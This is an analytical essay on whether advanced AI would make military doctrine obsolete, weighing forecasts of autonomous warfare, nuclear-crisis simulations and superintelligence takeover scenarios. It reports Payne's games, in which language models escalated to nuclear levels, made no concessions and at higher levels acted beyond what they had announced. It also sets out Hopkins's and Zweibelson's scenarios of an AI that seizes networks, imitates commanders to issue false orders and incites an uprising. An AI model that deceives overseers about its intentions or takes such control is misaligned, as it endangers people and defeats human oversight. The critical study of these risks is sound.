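This is a newspaper essay, not doctrine, and it ran on page 7 in a long-standing column on future warfare. Its English translator found no follow-up in later PLA writing, which turned to practical matters such as procurement. The essay shows that senior military academics could discuss uncontrollable AI in an official newspaper, but it is not evidence that the PLA is planning for it. Other Chinese authors have expected slower change. *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare* (Puranen and Kukkola, 2025), a study of Chinese and Russian military debates, reports a Chinese timetable from 2021 in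 which autonomous drones and small swarms increasingly operate outside their commanders' decision loop around 2050, and AGI commands whole formations only in an undefined distant future.

### Humanity's last order

James Lacey, a professor at the Marine Corps War College, expects the change much sooner. In *Humanity's Last Order* (Small Wars Journal, August 2026), he predicts that AI will entirely control at least the decisive early battles of wars after 2030. He thinks any force that keeps humans in the loop, or even on the loop, will lose.

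Lacey imagines thousands of swarms of thousands of drones each. Some drones would exist only to get shot down and report what hit them. Software agents would command the swarms. If a swarm of 10,000 drones with ten targets lost 1,000 of them at the first target, an agent could reassign the rest. If losses in the Taiwan Strait became too heavy, a more senior agent could abandon the operation there and attack somewhere else.

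Human commanders would control all this through "commander's intent". Today that means a short statement of what an operation should achieve, which lets subordinates improvise when their orders no longer fit. Lacey's version would probably run to tens of thousands of pages. Officers and AI systems would develop it together through thousands of simulations, and once the war began, no human would give the system another order. He therefore wants officers to study war more deeply than ever, although they would not direct the fighting. The decisive battles would be over before anyone could learn from them. Officers would also have to write down moral limits that earlier plans left to a commander's conscience.

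A system fighting alone has no commander to override the manual, so doctrine writers would have to specify in advance much of what manuals now leave to judgment. That is probably more than they could do, since even tens of thousands of pages cannot cover every situation. Lacey admits that AI may prove brittle and collapse when it meets something outside its training data, but he has removed the human supervisor who would be most useful then.

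His forecast is also narrower than its title suggests. People would still decide whether to start a war, although defences would have to respond to an attack without waiting for permission. Both sides might run out of drones and missiles before either had won, and soldiers would then have to take and hold ground. His prediction is therefore mainly about an opening campaign of strikes and cyberattacks.

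His present-day evidence is mixed. He reports that Maven, an AI-assisted American targeting system, made it possible to plan and carry out more than 13,000 strikes on Iran in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Fifty officers sharing the decisions would have had about seven each per day, so people could still have considered every strike. His Israeli example is more worrying. Early in the war in Gaza, a system called Lavender reportedly found targets so quickly that commanders had only 20 seconds to decide on each, so although a human was in the loop, he can't have checked much.

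### Testing the argument from speed

The argument that Lacey shares with some of the Chinese writers has three premises:

- Between capable forces, the side that decides faster wins.
- People who approve or supervise decisions slow them down.
- Rivals will remove those people, so every force must do the same or lose.

If all three are true, doctrine about commanders, staffs and orders will no longer describe how forces fight.

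Whether decision speed determines the outcome depends on how long the rest of the job takes. The table illustrates this with invented times, assuming a human needs 20 seconds to approve an action.

| Task | Time without approval | Time with approval | Effect of the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block a software attack | 0.1 seconds | 20.1 seconds | About 200 times slower |
| Launch an interceptor at a missile | 10 seconds | 30 seconds | 3 times slower |
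| Fly a drone to a distant target | 10 minutes | 10 minutes 20 seconds | 3 per cent slower |
| Move a brigade by road | 10 hours | 10 hours 20 seconds | Under 0.1 per cent slower |

Human decision-making is a serious handicap in the first two rows. Kania points out that air defences and ships' missile defences are already highly automated, though captains still command warships. In the last two rows, physical processes take most of the time, so faster decisions gain little. Small delays can still add up. If moving the brigade required 1,800 approvals one after another, they would take ten hours and double the journey time.

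Speed is also only one advantage among several. In the simulated reruns of 73 Easting, the Iraqi crews did far better when they had prepared. Preparation takes hours, so a faster computer can't make up for the lack of it once the enemy has arrived.

The claim that people slow a force down is clearest when they must approve every action. If a force generates 1,000 decisions a minute and each takes an officer 20 seconds, it needs about 333 officers working without a break. Even then, each decision waits 20 seconds. A supervisor on the loop causes no delay until he intervenes. Lacey replies that an evenly matched enemy would shatter the force the moment the supervisor did so. That may be true in some fights, but the delay is worthwhile if it stops a swarm from sinking neutral ships. A greater worry is that a person watching thousands of drones fight at machine speed might not notice a mistake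 in time to use his authority.

People can also make some decisions before the fighting starts. They can forbid attacks in certain areas, limit the kinds of target, or make a weapon switch itself off after an hour. Such rules take almost no time to apply in battle, but they work only for problems somebody foresaw.

The evidence on whether rivals will remove humans from command is mixed. PLA commanders have tended to distrust subordinates and bypass the chain of command to direct units themselves. Kania thinks AI might appeal to them as a way to avoid depending on unreliable people. But leaders who dislike delegating to officers may also dislike delegating to software, and the Communist Party will not want machines that challenge its authority. In 2017 Tencent shut down two chatbots after they appeared to criticise the Party, with comments calling it corrupt and incompetent. Rong and Hu, writing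 more than seven years later, still wanted AI under human control.

The prediction could still come true if each country gives up human control for fear that the other is about to. The PLA has studied American military AI projects closely, and Lacey in turn cites a Chinese announcement that one soldier can control 200 drones. Jamming could also lead countries to give up human control, regardless of speed, because a drone that loses contact with its operator has to decide for itself or abandon the mission.

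The argument that combat is too fast for human commanders is strong for cyber defence, missile defence and perhaps dense drone battles, where doctrine would have to specify what people decide before the fight. It is much weaker for a whole campaign, because units move at the speed of trucks and governments have to decide when to stop fighting.

### Human judgment when prediction is cheap

In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay argue that AI will make people more important in war. They describe current AI as a technology for prediction, by which they mean using known data to fill in missing information. A decision also requires judgment about which outcomes matter and how much. When prediction becomes easier, people use more of it, and the other ingredients of a decision, including judgment, become more valuable.

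A simple example shows the difference. A ship's radar detects an aircraft that may be attacking or may be an airliner. The AI gives a probability p that it is an attacker. Let L be the harm from failing to shoot at an attacker, and C the harm from shooting down an airliner. Shooting causes less expected harm when pL > (1 − p)C, which means when:

p > C / (L + C)

If shooting down an airliner is as bad as failing to stop an attacker, the captain should shoot when the probability that an aircraft is hostile is above 50 per cent. If shooting down an airliner is nine times worse, he should wait for 90 per cent. A better radar or a better AI improves the estimate of that probability, but neither can determine how much worse one mistake is than the other. Faster predictions also mean more such choices.

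Goldfarb and Lindsay add that AI works best with plentiful, reliable data and a clear goal, and war often lacks both. An enemy will also try to corrupt the data. They therefore expect forces that rely on AI to depend heavily on people who can interpret confusing situations and revise their aims.

This is a good reply to enthusiasm about narrow AI, but human-level AI weakens it, because weighing one harm against another is cognitive work too. Such a system could study thousands of a captain's past decisions and predict how he would compare the two mistakes. It might even exercise this skill of judgment more consistently than he does when tired or frightened.

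Judgment can also mean the authority to decide. An AI might predict a president's choice perfectly and still have no right to make it, and a government may want a person it can hold responsible. The value of C also depends on what a country is fighting for, which can change during a war. These are good reasons for people to set the aims and limits of a war, but they don't show that people must be in the loop during a missile attack, because a captain can set the threshold before he sails. On this narrower reading, Goldfarb and Lindsay's reply fits fairly well with Lacey's advice to educate officers more deeply. The dispute is about whether people can state their judgments fully enough in advance, and Lacey is much too confident that they can.

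### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the war scholar Kenneth Payne tested what language models do when they have to weigh such harms themselves. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games. The games were turn-based, so they tested the models' choices and not their speed.

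On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at once. They chose from 30 options, described in words, that ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. A nuclear action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of becoming more extreme by accident, and only the side that took it knew the escalation was accidental. Nine games had no deadline except a 40-turn limit, and the other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns.

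The table leaves the games that models played against themselves out of the wins, but includes them in the last column.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games in which it reached the tactical nuclear level or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% |

At least one side reached that level in 95 per cent of games, and in 76 per cent at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack. Payne describes the first figure as tactical nuclear use, but the level also covers the more extreme threats above it, so actual use may have been less common. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, once because Gemini chose it and twice because accidents escalated lesser nuclear actions by GPT-5.2. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. When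 one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

These figures come from a game whose rules encouraged escalation. The side that took the more extreme action generally gained territory, and a large enough gain won the game. In one scenario, the players were told that whoever struck first would probably survive. A model playing to win therefore had good reason to escalate. Payne also didn't have humans play under the same rules for comparison. He cites an earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were more aggressive than human experts in an imaginary crisis between the United States and China, but that study used a different game and older models. His results therefore can't show how often an AI would use nuclear weapons in a real war.

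Payne's games are better evidence that a model's restraint can depend on its circumstances. GPT-5.2's median peak escalation was moving nuclear weapons forward in games without a deadline, but went beyond threatening to destroy cities in games with one. Payne cautions that he could not fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios that contained them, and that 21 games are too few for firm statistics. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time at low levels of escalation, but at higher levels it went further than it had announced in 60 to 70 per cent of cases.

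An officer who had watched either model only in calm exercises could have badly misjudged what it would do in a crisis. Simulations can reveal such changes in behavior, though they can't show how likely they are in a real war. Under Lacey's plan, officers would have to find them all before the fighting began, because nobody could step in afterwards.

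## Attacks on minds and on the authority to command

A superintelligence might defeat a country without beating its armed forces in battle or finding its submarines. It could turn citizens against their government, or send soldiers false orders that seem to come from their own commanders. The country could lose even with working weapons and excellent doctrine, because it had prepared for a different kind of war.

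Two American military authors have argued this at length. One of them, Hopkins, imagines a superintelligence that needs only the technology of 2022 and an internet connection, with no satellites, interceptors or robot factories. The testing and production that would delay a new weapon therefore hardly slow it down.

### How Hopkins built his scenario

Hopkins could not collect data on a machine that doesn't exist, so he wrote a story about one and then scored the damage it described. He adapted his method from a scenario guide by Hannah Kosow and Robert Gaßner. Organisations normally use the method to picture a future they want, with a workshop of experts to agree on how to get there, but Hopkins applied it to a future he feared and worked alone, with comments from his thesis committee.

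He first worked out what the machine could do. He took skills that AI already had, such as faking voices and winning strategy games, added common sense and other abilities that human-level AI would need, and assumed expert knowledge of fields such as psychology and military science. From these he inferred 13 capabilities in three tiers. The lowest tier includes imitating people in real time and "network dominance", the power to read and alter almost anything on a digital network. The middle tier includes manipulating people's behaviour. The top tier consists of raising an insurgent force and "commandeering" real soldiers and police by giving them false orders. Blocking a capability in a lower tier would also weaken the ones above it. Network dominance matters most because everything the machine does in the story depends on it or gains a great deal from it.

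Hopkins calls this process "intuitive inference" and believes it keeps his predictions from being science fiction. It ties each capability to something real, but it can't show that the capability would be good enough. Software could already imitate a voice in 2022, but deceiving an admiral while he asks questions and his staff compare notes is much harder.

He then considered four futures in which the machine could arrive, combining high or low rivalry between the great powers with high or low international cooperation on AI research.

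| Future | Rivalry | Cooperation on AI | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technocracy | Low | High | Countries share the benefits and work on common problems |
| ASI Parity Cold War | High | High | Both sides have similar AI and avoid open war |
| Singularity Race | Low | Low | Governments take over AI research and hoard the results |
| ASI Enhanced Conflict | High | Low | Each side attacks the other's AI, and open war comes closer |

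The story starts near the middle of this range, with a little more rivalry than friendship. Hopkins took the setting from a US intelligence forecast for 2040, in which America and China compete but avoid war for the sake of their economies. Governments are busy with narrower kinds of AI, and a private company surprises them by building superintelligence first. Its billionaire owner wants to replace the United States as the dominant world power. Hopkins expects a hostile state would pursue the same objectives as the owner: protect the machine, stop anyone else from building one, weaken the great powers and keep making the machine more intelligent.

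In the story, *Operation Daedalus*, the machine wrecks a rival's research and plants false newspaper articles that make war with China seem inevitable. In April 2040, a Chinese general and an American admiral each get a call at night from what sounds like a trusted superior, and a war follows. While American forces fight abroad, a phone app directs an armed uprising at home. The owner then presents his machine to the United Nations, where it offers to lead humanity.

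Hopkins scored the result with a risk matrix from a Joint Staff manual. He identified three "centres of gravity", or sources of strength that American power depends on, and combined the strategic value of each with the severity of the harm.

| Centre of gravity | What goes wrong | Strategic value | Harm | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security of the home base | An uprising stops forces from deploying abroad | Vital | Existential | Extreme |
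| Command of deployed forces | False orders start a major war | Global | Catastrophic | Major |
| Diplomatic and economic interests abroad | Hostile propaganda, then attacks on embassies and businesses | Regional | Catastrophic | Major |

Hopkins rated how bad each loss would be if it happened, but not how likely it was, and people usually mean both when they talk about risk. An asteroid strike on Washington would also rate as extreme, however unlikely it was. Hopkins nevertheless writes in his abstract that superintelligence poses "an extreme risk to future operations in the mid and possibly near term", which a reader could easily take as a forecast.

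### The planning gap and the digital dilemma

Hopkins's "planning gap" is the distance on his chart between the war that Army doctrine prepared for in 2022 and a war involving superintelligence. He traces it to assumptions that American planners had never needed to state. They assumed they would fight abroad from a safe home base that supplied troops, equipment and political direction. They also assumed that the orders reaching a unit in the Pacific came from its own commanders.

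These assumptions deserve attention even if the story seems far-fetched. During bombing raids in 1943, German-speaking British operators broadcast false instructions to German night-fighter pilots, so Hopkins goes too far when he says there has never been a historical reason to worry that remote communications would let an enemy take over deployed forces. The British operators could confuse some pilots for a night. Hopkins imagines an enemy that can deceive any officer on any channel, using the right voice and face and knowledge of the officer's private life.

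Hopkins acknowledges that his advice faces a dilemma. Digital networks, centralised headquarters and autonomous weapons all give a superintelligence more to seize. A drone that flies beside a piloted aircraft is a great help to the pilot, but an enemy who took control of it could use it to fire at the pilot. An army could protect itself by relying less on such systems, but it might then lose to an ordinary rival long before any superintelligence arrived. Hopkins therefore expects armed forces to keep automating, even if their leaders recognise the danger.

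He leaves the dilemma unsolved, though a force could hedge by keeping some units that can fight without networks. He recommends research into how commanders should confirm orders if an enemy can alter anything on a network and imitate any leader perfectly. He also suggests studying how to shut down a whole country's internet, although mobile and satellite connections would make that difficult and the damage to ordinary life would be enormous.

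Checking orders takes time, which conflicts with the pressure for speed in machine combat. A force that removes people from its decisions so it can act faster also loses those who might notice a false order. An admiral who had to wait for a courier would be very hard to deceive but would respond too slowly to a real attack.

The danger depends on what the attacker wants. Suppose that a false order has a 10 per cent chance of deceiving any one commander, independently of the others. An attacker who tries 20 commanders and needs only one to open fire has about an 88 per cent chance of success. An attacker who needs five particular commanders to obey has a one in 100,000 chance. Provoking a dangerous incident is therefore much easier than taking control of a fleet. A failed attempt would also lower the attacker's odds, because the commander who saw through it could warn the others if he could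 still reach them.

### The singleton paradox

Hopkins assumes that somebody controls the superintelligence. In *The Singleton Paradox*, Zweibelson (2023) considers what would happen to war if nobody did. He takes the term "singleton" from Nick Bostrom, who uses it for a single authority that makes the most important decisions for a whole civilisation. No empire or ideology has ever become one, but a superintelligent AI might.

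A government would build such an AI to make itself safer, but the AI could end all war or start a catastrophic one, and the government would probably not get to choose which. The AI might persuade other countries to abandon their own projects and protect everyone in return, or it might attack them before their AI was ready. In the nuclear arms race, people on both sides kept control of their weapons and shared a human outlook on life, which helped deterrence work. Zweibelson doubts that the balance would last if one country handed its defence policy to a machine with a different outlook. People might not even know what had happened to them, and in one possible outcome he describes, they live in a zoo whose bars they can't perceive.

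In *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged*, Zweibelson (2023) distinguishes war from warfare. War is organised violence, which people invented and whose meaning depends on what they believe about it. Warfare is how they carry it out according to those beliefs. The stirrup, firearms and the atomic bomb all transformed warfare, but people still decided whether to fight and what for. A cruise missile, Zweibelson remarks, can't decide to study poetry or join an antiwar protest. An AI with its own aims might make such choices, and so might change war itself.

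He also compares war to money, which keeps its value only while people believe in it. Iraqi banknotes with Saddam Hussein's portrait became worthless when his government fell. Military authority similarly rests on belief. A general can command a division only as long as thousands of people accept his right to do so, and an enemy who ended that acceptance would not have to destroy the division.

### Phantasmal war and the final battle

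In 2023 Zweibelson thought superintelligent singletons were "decades if not centuries away". In *Strong Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he expects AGI, by which he means superintelligence, within a decade and regards 2027 to 2030 as the most volatile period. He concludes that virtually everything now understood about modern warfare will be irrelevant in the 2030s or, at the latest, the 2040s.

The cause would be what he calls "phantasmal war", which its victims can't perceive or make sense of. It targets a society's shared idea of what is real. An AGI might combine untraceable cyberattacks, financial collapse, faked videos and the failure of essential services until people no longer knew what to believe. The AGI would not need to defeat the army, because soldiers would see no reason to leave their barracks.

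Zweibelson illustrates this with his own short stories. In one, Chinese ships approach Taiwan and 80 per cent of the Taiwanese lose the will to resist reunification almost overnight. The other 20 per cent don't use certain social media or have little access to computers. In another, an American AGI and a Chinese AGI fight for a few hours in 2030. Nearly all advanced technology stops working, people are left in seventeenth-century conditions, and neither country is sure who won.

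To make sense of such a war, Zweibelson proposes a theory called "techno-eschatology". Eschatology is religious thought about the end of the world. The game theorist Anatol Rapoport applied the word to theories in which a final battle ends all war. Believers in Armageddon hold such a theory, as do Marxists who expect a worldwide workers' revolution. In Zweibelson's theory, AGI plays the role of God or the working class. The race to build it might lead to one last conflict and then to paradise, extinction or some other world in which people no longer wage war.

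This deliberately breaks with Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general whose book *On War* still influences Western doctrine. Clausewitz described war as an act of force to compel the enemy to do one's will, for a political purpose. In Zweibelson's reading of the tradition that followed, an armed force attacks the enemy's army to make the enemy's government and people give up. He thinks an AGI could skip the army and attack the people's understanding of events. It might also pursue goals that no state has, and it would have no reason to follow theories drawn from wars between people.

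He thinks the old theory may help while governments are still racing to build AGI, and that a country that loses the race will probably cling to it. But he thinks it would be worthless against an AGI acting for itself. For that he prefers Sun Tzu, the ancient Chinese writer who taught that all warfare is deception and that a great general can win without a battle.

### The nature of war and its character

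The usual reply is that new technology changes the character of war but not its nature. The character of war is how people fight at a particular time, including their weapons, tactics and organisation. Its nature is what all wars have in common, which Clausewitz described as a mixture of passion, chance and political reason. On this view, a doctrine writer may have to replace everything in the manual about tanks but can keep the advice to connect each operation to a political aim and to expect plans to go wrong.

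Frank Hoffman, an American defence scholar, examined this reply in *Will War's Nature Change in the Seventh Military Revolution?* (2017). He added two revolutions to Murray and Knox's list of five military revolutions, with the information revolution as the sixth and an "autonomous revolution" of robots and learning machines as the seventh. He discussed how such machines might affect each part of Clausewitz's mixture, and concluded that war would remain politically directed violence, full of friction, even with intelligent machines at every level.

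Clausewitz used "friction" to mean the accidents, errors and confusion that make simple things difficult in war. Friction is a good objection to phantasmal war, because Zweibelson's AGI hardly suffers from it. A real AGI would have to keep an enormous number of lies consistent with each other and with what people could see for themselves. Its information about the enemy would sometimes be wrong, and the enemy might have an AI looking for inconsistencies.

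Hoffman's conclusion fits less well if the attacker uses no violence. If an AI persuaded Taiwan to surrender without a shot, China would have achieved the political aim of a war, yet a strict follower of Clausewitz would have to say no war had taken place. The Chinese scholars Rong and Hu avoided this problem by keeping coercion in their definition of war and treating bloodshed as optional.

Much of this dispute is about the word "war". When one state uses AGI to break another, it is still trying to impose its will for a political purpose, and Clausewitz's theory can cover that if "force" includes sabotage and deception. An AGI that serves no state challenges the theory more seriously, though even it would have aims and might meet resistance. Doctrine writers need to know whether troops can trust their orders and whether the home base will keep supplying them, and they don't have to settle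 the definition of war to address either question. A hostile AI could threaten both the orders and the supplies while everyone still considered it peacetime.

### What a scenario can show

Both authors rely heavily on fiction, and Hopkins defends the practice with two historical examples. He says Hector Bywater's 1925 book about an American campaign across the Pacific islands prompted the United States to rewrite its war plan against Japan. *The Battle of Dorking*, George Chesney's 1871 story of a German invasion of England, attracted so much attention that the prime minister responded to it. These cases show that stories can influence defence policy, but they are mixed evidence that stories predict well, since American forces did fight across the Pacific from island to island but Germany never invaded England.

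A scenario can show that a chain of events is coherent, but not that it is likely. Vivid detail can mislead, because each added detail makes a story more convincing but less probable. Suppose a plot like Hopkins's needs six steps to succeed, and each has an 80 per cent chance once the earlier ones have worked, though nobody has a sound basis for that figure. The whole plot would then have about a 26 per cent chance. An attacker could also try other plots, so the chance that at least one succeeds is higher than the chance for any single plot.

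Hopkins and Zweibelson both assume the capabilities their stories depend on. Hopkins assumes that the machine obeys its owner and can enter almost any network. AI has become much better at finding software flaws since 2022, as Anthropic's Mythos model shows, so the second assumption looks less fanciful than it did. But defenders can use the same skill to repair the flaws, and Hopkins also assumes that there is no rival superintelligence. Zweibelson assumes an intelligence so far beyond ours that resistance is almost pointless. He groups the sceptics as "boomers" in denial, although he concedes that delays and bottlenecks might still prevent AGI.

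Phantasmal war is especially hard to test because, in its purest form, a successful attack leaves no evidence. A country where life seems normal may be at peace, or it may have been completely defeated without anyone noticing. A staff can't write doctrine for an undetectable defeat because it couldn't tell whether the doctrine was working. The cyberattacks, bank failures and faked videos in Zweibelson's account are more useful to planners because people would notice them. He accepts that today's AI can't produce phantasmal conflict, and most of his recommendations concern AI policy, such as export controls on chips and better security at AI companies, which would be of very little use to someone writing an Army manual.

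Hopkins and Zweibelson could reply that planners have to consider severe cases before the evidence arrives. Hopkins points out that if a warning leads people to prevent a disaster, nothing is left to prove the warning right. He therefore says that the true significance of his study would show only if its predictions failed. Zweibelson recalls that weeks before the Wright brothers flew in 1903, the *New York Times* thought aeroplanes were up to ten million years away.

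This is a good reason to study an unlikely disaster, but it gives little help in choosing which disasters to study, because it applies to any catastrophe someone can imagine. One newspaper's mistake about aeroplanes is also weak evidence that sceptics are wrong about AGI. Likelihood still matters when a precaution has drawbacks. If the loss it would prevent is 1,000 times as large as those drawbacks, the precaution is worth taking when the chance of the loss is above 0.1 per cent. If the loss is only five times as large, the chance has to be above 20 per cent. Severity alone probably justifies adding a second, separate way to confirm an order to open fire, because the drawbacks are small, but it does not justify giving up most digital systems.

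### Persuasion and false orders

Both stories also assume that an AI could talk large numbers of people into drastic acts. Hopkins's insurgents raid police stations, and Zweibelson's Taiwanese give up their independence. But their friends, officers and government would presumably be arguing against these acts, perhaps with AI of their own.

Hopkins inferred this power from two others, imitating people in real time and sending each person tailored information, but did not measure it. As a present-day example, Zweibelson cites a news report of scammers who used AI to impersonate a Philadelphia woman's granddaughter. Such fraud depends on hiding who is speaking, so it is poor evidence that an AI could change anyone's politics.

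Hopkins's scenario needs far fewer converts than Zweibelson's. Zweibelson's Taiwanese story works only if an AI can change most of a population's minds almost at once, while Hopkins's American uprising begins with people who already distrust the government and own weapons. In a country of 250 million adults, one in 10,000 would be 25,000 people, and an AI could talk to far more of the population at once than any team of human recruiters. But many of the 25,000 might talk to the police. Hopkins avoids this problem by having the AI stay ahead of every investigation, which again depends on network dominance.

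False orders don't require persuasion of this kind, because an officer who obeys an imitation of his commander thinks he is doing his duty. Hopkins's sources include one imitation that succeeded and one that failed. In 2019 *Forbes* reported that fraudsters had used a faked voice to cheat a chief executive out of $243,000. In March 2022 a faked video showed President Zelensky telling Ukrainians to surrender, but they kept fighting. The fraudsters had to deceive only one man in private, while the makers of the video had to deceive a whole army whose president could deny it in public. A false order to a single ship's captain at night would be more like the fraud.

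## Which parts of warfare would change and which would not

New weapons could make a manual's advice on air combat useless but leave its advice on command intact. People who say that AI would make doctrine worthless often overlook this and talk as if warfare either all changes or all stays the same. Matan Chorev, who directs RAND's research on global and emerging risks, says in Homeland Security News Wire's *AI, China, and the New Risks to U.S. Security* that it is never true that everything we know about the world disappears overnight, though he still expects "some significant discontinuities".

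In the RAND report *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Burdette and colleagues (2026) look for discontinuities in four contests. They suppose that AI has removed human brainpower as a limit and ask what would still hold a force back. This assumption grants most of what believers in a revolution claim. Intelligence can't simply remove the limits that remain, such as missing information. They call the assessment preliminary and state some findings more firmly than others.

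| Contest | Finding | Wording | Effect on present doctrine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity against quality | Many cheap robots gain on a few expensive weapons | "Could" | Undermines reliance on superior weapons |
| Hiding against finding | Better deception offsets better sensors | "Could" | Makes deception a routine task |
| Centralised against decentralised command | A mixture of the two stays best | "Will" | Confirms mission command |
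| Cyber attack against defence | Defence gains in the long term | "Could" | Keeps the need to fight with damaged networks |

### Quantity against quality

For decades, American forces have preferred a few excellent weapons to many ordinary ones. *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, an article published by the US Army War College, points out that the Army's concept for fighting in several domains at once assumes that the Army will have better technology and make better decisions than the enemy. If a rival can build drones and munitions faster, the Army may hold that superiority only for short periods, and it may shrink as a war goes on.

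AI makes it cheaper to field large forces. A robot aircraft needs no cockpit, ejection seat or pilot training, and an air force can store it for years like a missile. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won* cites a RAND estimate that a crewed Chinese J-20 fighter costs about 4.7 times as much as a robot fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie.

To work out how many cheap aircraft would beat a few good ones, Burdette and colleagues use equations that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester wrote around the time of the First World War. Suppose one side has A aircraft, each of which destroys enemies at rate α, and the other has B aircraft with rate β. Each side's losses depend on how many enemies are shooting at it:

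dA/dt = −βB and dB/dt = −αA

Multiplying the first equation by αA and the second by βB makes both right-hand sides −αβAB, so αA² and βB² fall at the same rate and their difference stays constant. The side that starts with the larger value will still have aircraft when the other has none. This is Lanchester's square law, under which a force's fighting strength is the effectiveness of each unit times the square of the number of units. The number is squared because a larger force both fires more shots and gives the enemy more targets to destroy.

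In the RAND example, 300 excellent fighters meet 950 cheaper drones. Each fighter is nine times as effective as a drone, so the fighters' strength is 9 × 300², or 810,000, compared with 950², or 902,500, for the drones. The drones win with about 304 left. The fighters destroy just over two drones for each fighter lost, not nine, because they start outnumbered and the odds get worse with every loss.

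If each fighter is worth nine drones, the drones need only three times the fighters' numbers to break even, since three is the square root of nine. If each fighter costs as much as a J-20 and each drone as much as the robot, the drone force is also about a third cheaper. At that price ratio of about 4.7 to one, drones remain the better buy until each fighter is worth about 22 of them (4.7 squared). If each fighter were worth 100 drones, the drones would need ten times the fighters' numbers and would cost over twice as much.

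Burdette and colleagues think nine to one is probably about the largest advantage that quality can give against a sophisticated enemy. They take the figure from 1945, when Germany's Me 262 jet had roughly that advantage over the American P-51D Mustang. This historical limit is weak evidence about AI, because anyone who expects AI to produce decades of weapons development in a few years also expects it to exceed the limit. Some battles, such as 73 Easting, have been far more lopsided, but the losing army there made basic mistakes.

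The square law also assumes that every aircraft can attack any enemy and that both forces are present from the start. The table uses the same aircraft but changes those conditions.

| Conditions | Result |
|---|---|
| Every aircraft can attack every enemy | Drones win with about 304 left |
| Aircraft fight in separate duels | Fighters win with about 194 left |
| Drones arrive in two waves of 475 | Fighters win with about 200 left |

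In the duels, strength is effectiveness times the number of aircraft, so the fighters have 2,700 to the drones' 950. *Drones and the Changing Character of War* dates the change from one law to the other to the arrival of machine guns and modern artillery. Before then, a force twice as large was twice as powerful, and afterwards it was four times as deadly. Air combat doesn't seem to have made that change completely. Loss records from the Battle of Britain, the Pacific war and Korea suggest that massing aircraft brought no such tactical advantage, which is a problem for this example because it involves aircraft.

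Drones might fit the square law better than piloted planes did, because software could divide targets among hundreds of them at once. *Achieving Victory Through Quantity* (McCauley, 2026) describes a *PLA Daily* article of 17 March 2026 that makes this argument. The article cites the square law and predicts that connected swarms will win by numbers, provided that China can control costs, mass-produce the drones and keep supplying units. If one side jams the connections, the drones may end up fighting something like separate duels.

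Missile attacks follow different arithmetic, which the American naval officer Wayne Hughes set out in his "salvo equations". Suppose five ships can each shoot down six missiles at once, and two hits sink a ship. The ships can stop a salvo of 30 missiles, but if 40 are fired, ten get through, enough to sink all five. Cheap weapons matter because they can exhaust the defence, and whoever fires first may destroy the enemy's weapons before they can be used.

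The 2026 war with Iran is a better test than any of these calculations, though only of present technology. Scharre, in a 2026 essay on the war, reports that Iran launched more than 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones over 39 days, even though American aircraft controlled the sky. At least eight American aircraft were lost or damaged, including an E-3 Sentry, a $300 million radar plane, which was hit at a base in the Gulf. The United States then had only 15 E-3s left, with no replacement close. Air doctrine that depends on scarce aircraft at bases within enemy range already looks doubtful, whatever happens with human-level AI.

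The finding on quantity is therefore plausible in direction, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Modellers have long worried that they know very little about how real combat works, which the Dupuy Institute, which studies combat records, calls the "base of sand" problem. Expensive weapons would also keep some roles, as Burdette and colleagues accept, because cheap drones without the range to reach a battle don't count toward a side's numbers in Lanchester's equation.

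### Hiding against finding

AI can combine satellite images, radar returns and intercepted signals much faster than human analysts can. In *Four Battlegrounds*, Scharre expects this to make forces increasingly hard to hide and the battlefield more lethal. He compares this change to the growth of firepower before the First World War. A Napoleonic soldier crossing open ground towards a fixed defence faced about two shots on average. By 1916 the figure was 200, and armies took three and a half years of war to adapt their tactics.

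Burdette and colleagues expect hiders to keep up by using AI too. Their "fog of war machines" resemble the ones Edward Geist, a member of the team, had already proposed to protect nuclear forces. Such a system would produce fakes, schedule movements for gaps in satellite coverage, and sometimes reveal real units to add to the confusion. Famous deceptions, such as the phantom armies before D-Day, often depended on talented amateurs, but software could make deception part of every operation.

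One reason they give is that combining reports from many sensors into a single picture is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that is always both exact and fast. If each of 50 reports could be genuine or fake, there are about a million billion combinations. But a commander rarely needs an exact answer, and computers often find good approximate answers to NP-hard problems. The better reason is that even a superintelligence can't analyse information it doesn't have.

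The value of decoys depends on how accurately the enemy can identify them. Suppose an army has ten launchers and 90 decoys, and the enemy's AI classifies each correctly 90 per cent of the time. It will target nine launchers and nine decoys, so half its targets are real. If the army puts out 990 decoys, the AI will target 99 of them along with the nine launchers, and only one target in 12 is real. But if the AI's accuracy rises to 99 per cent, 990 decoys produce only about ten false targets. The army therefore has to keep improving its decoys and can't rely on adding more.

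A hider might also make real forces look fake. An article in War on the Rocks suggested that a force could put the telltale flaws of a "deepfake" into its own genuine signals. Software trained to spot forgeries would then discard true information.

Scharre and the RAND team disagree about how transparent the battlefield will become, but both expect camouflage, deception and decoys to become more important. A doctrine writer can plan for this without knowing who is right. Surprising the enemy remains a principle of war, but deception can no longer be left to a few specialists. How well the RAND finding holds up depends on whether forces pay for these measures and whether their decoys improve as fast as the enemy's sensors.

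### Centralised against decentralised command

Burdette and colleagues think mission command will survive AI, rather than give way to a single brilliant system that directs every unit or to swarms that each decide everything for themselves. Under mission command, which Western armies already teach, senior commanders set the aims and local units decide how to achieve them.

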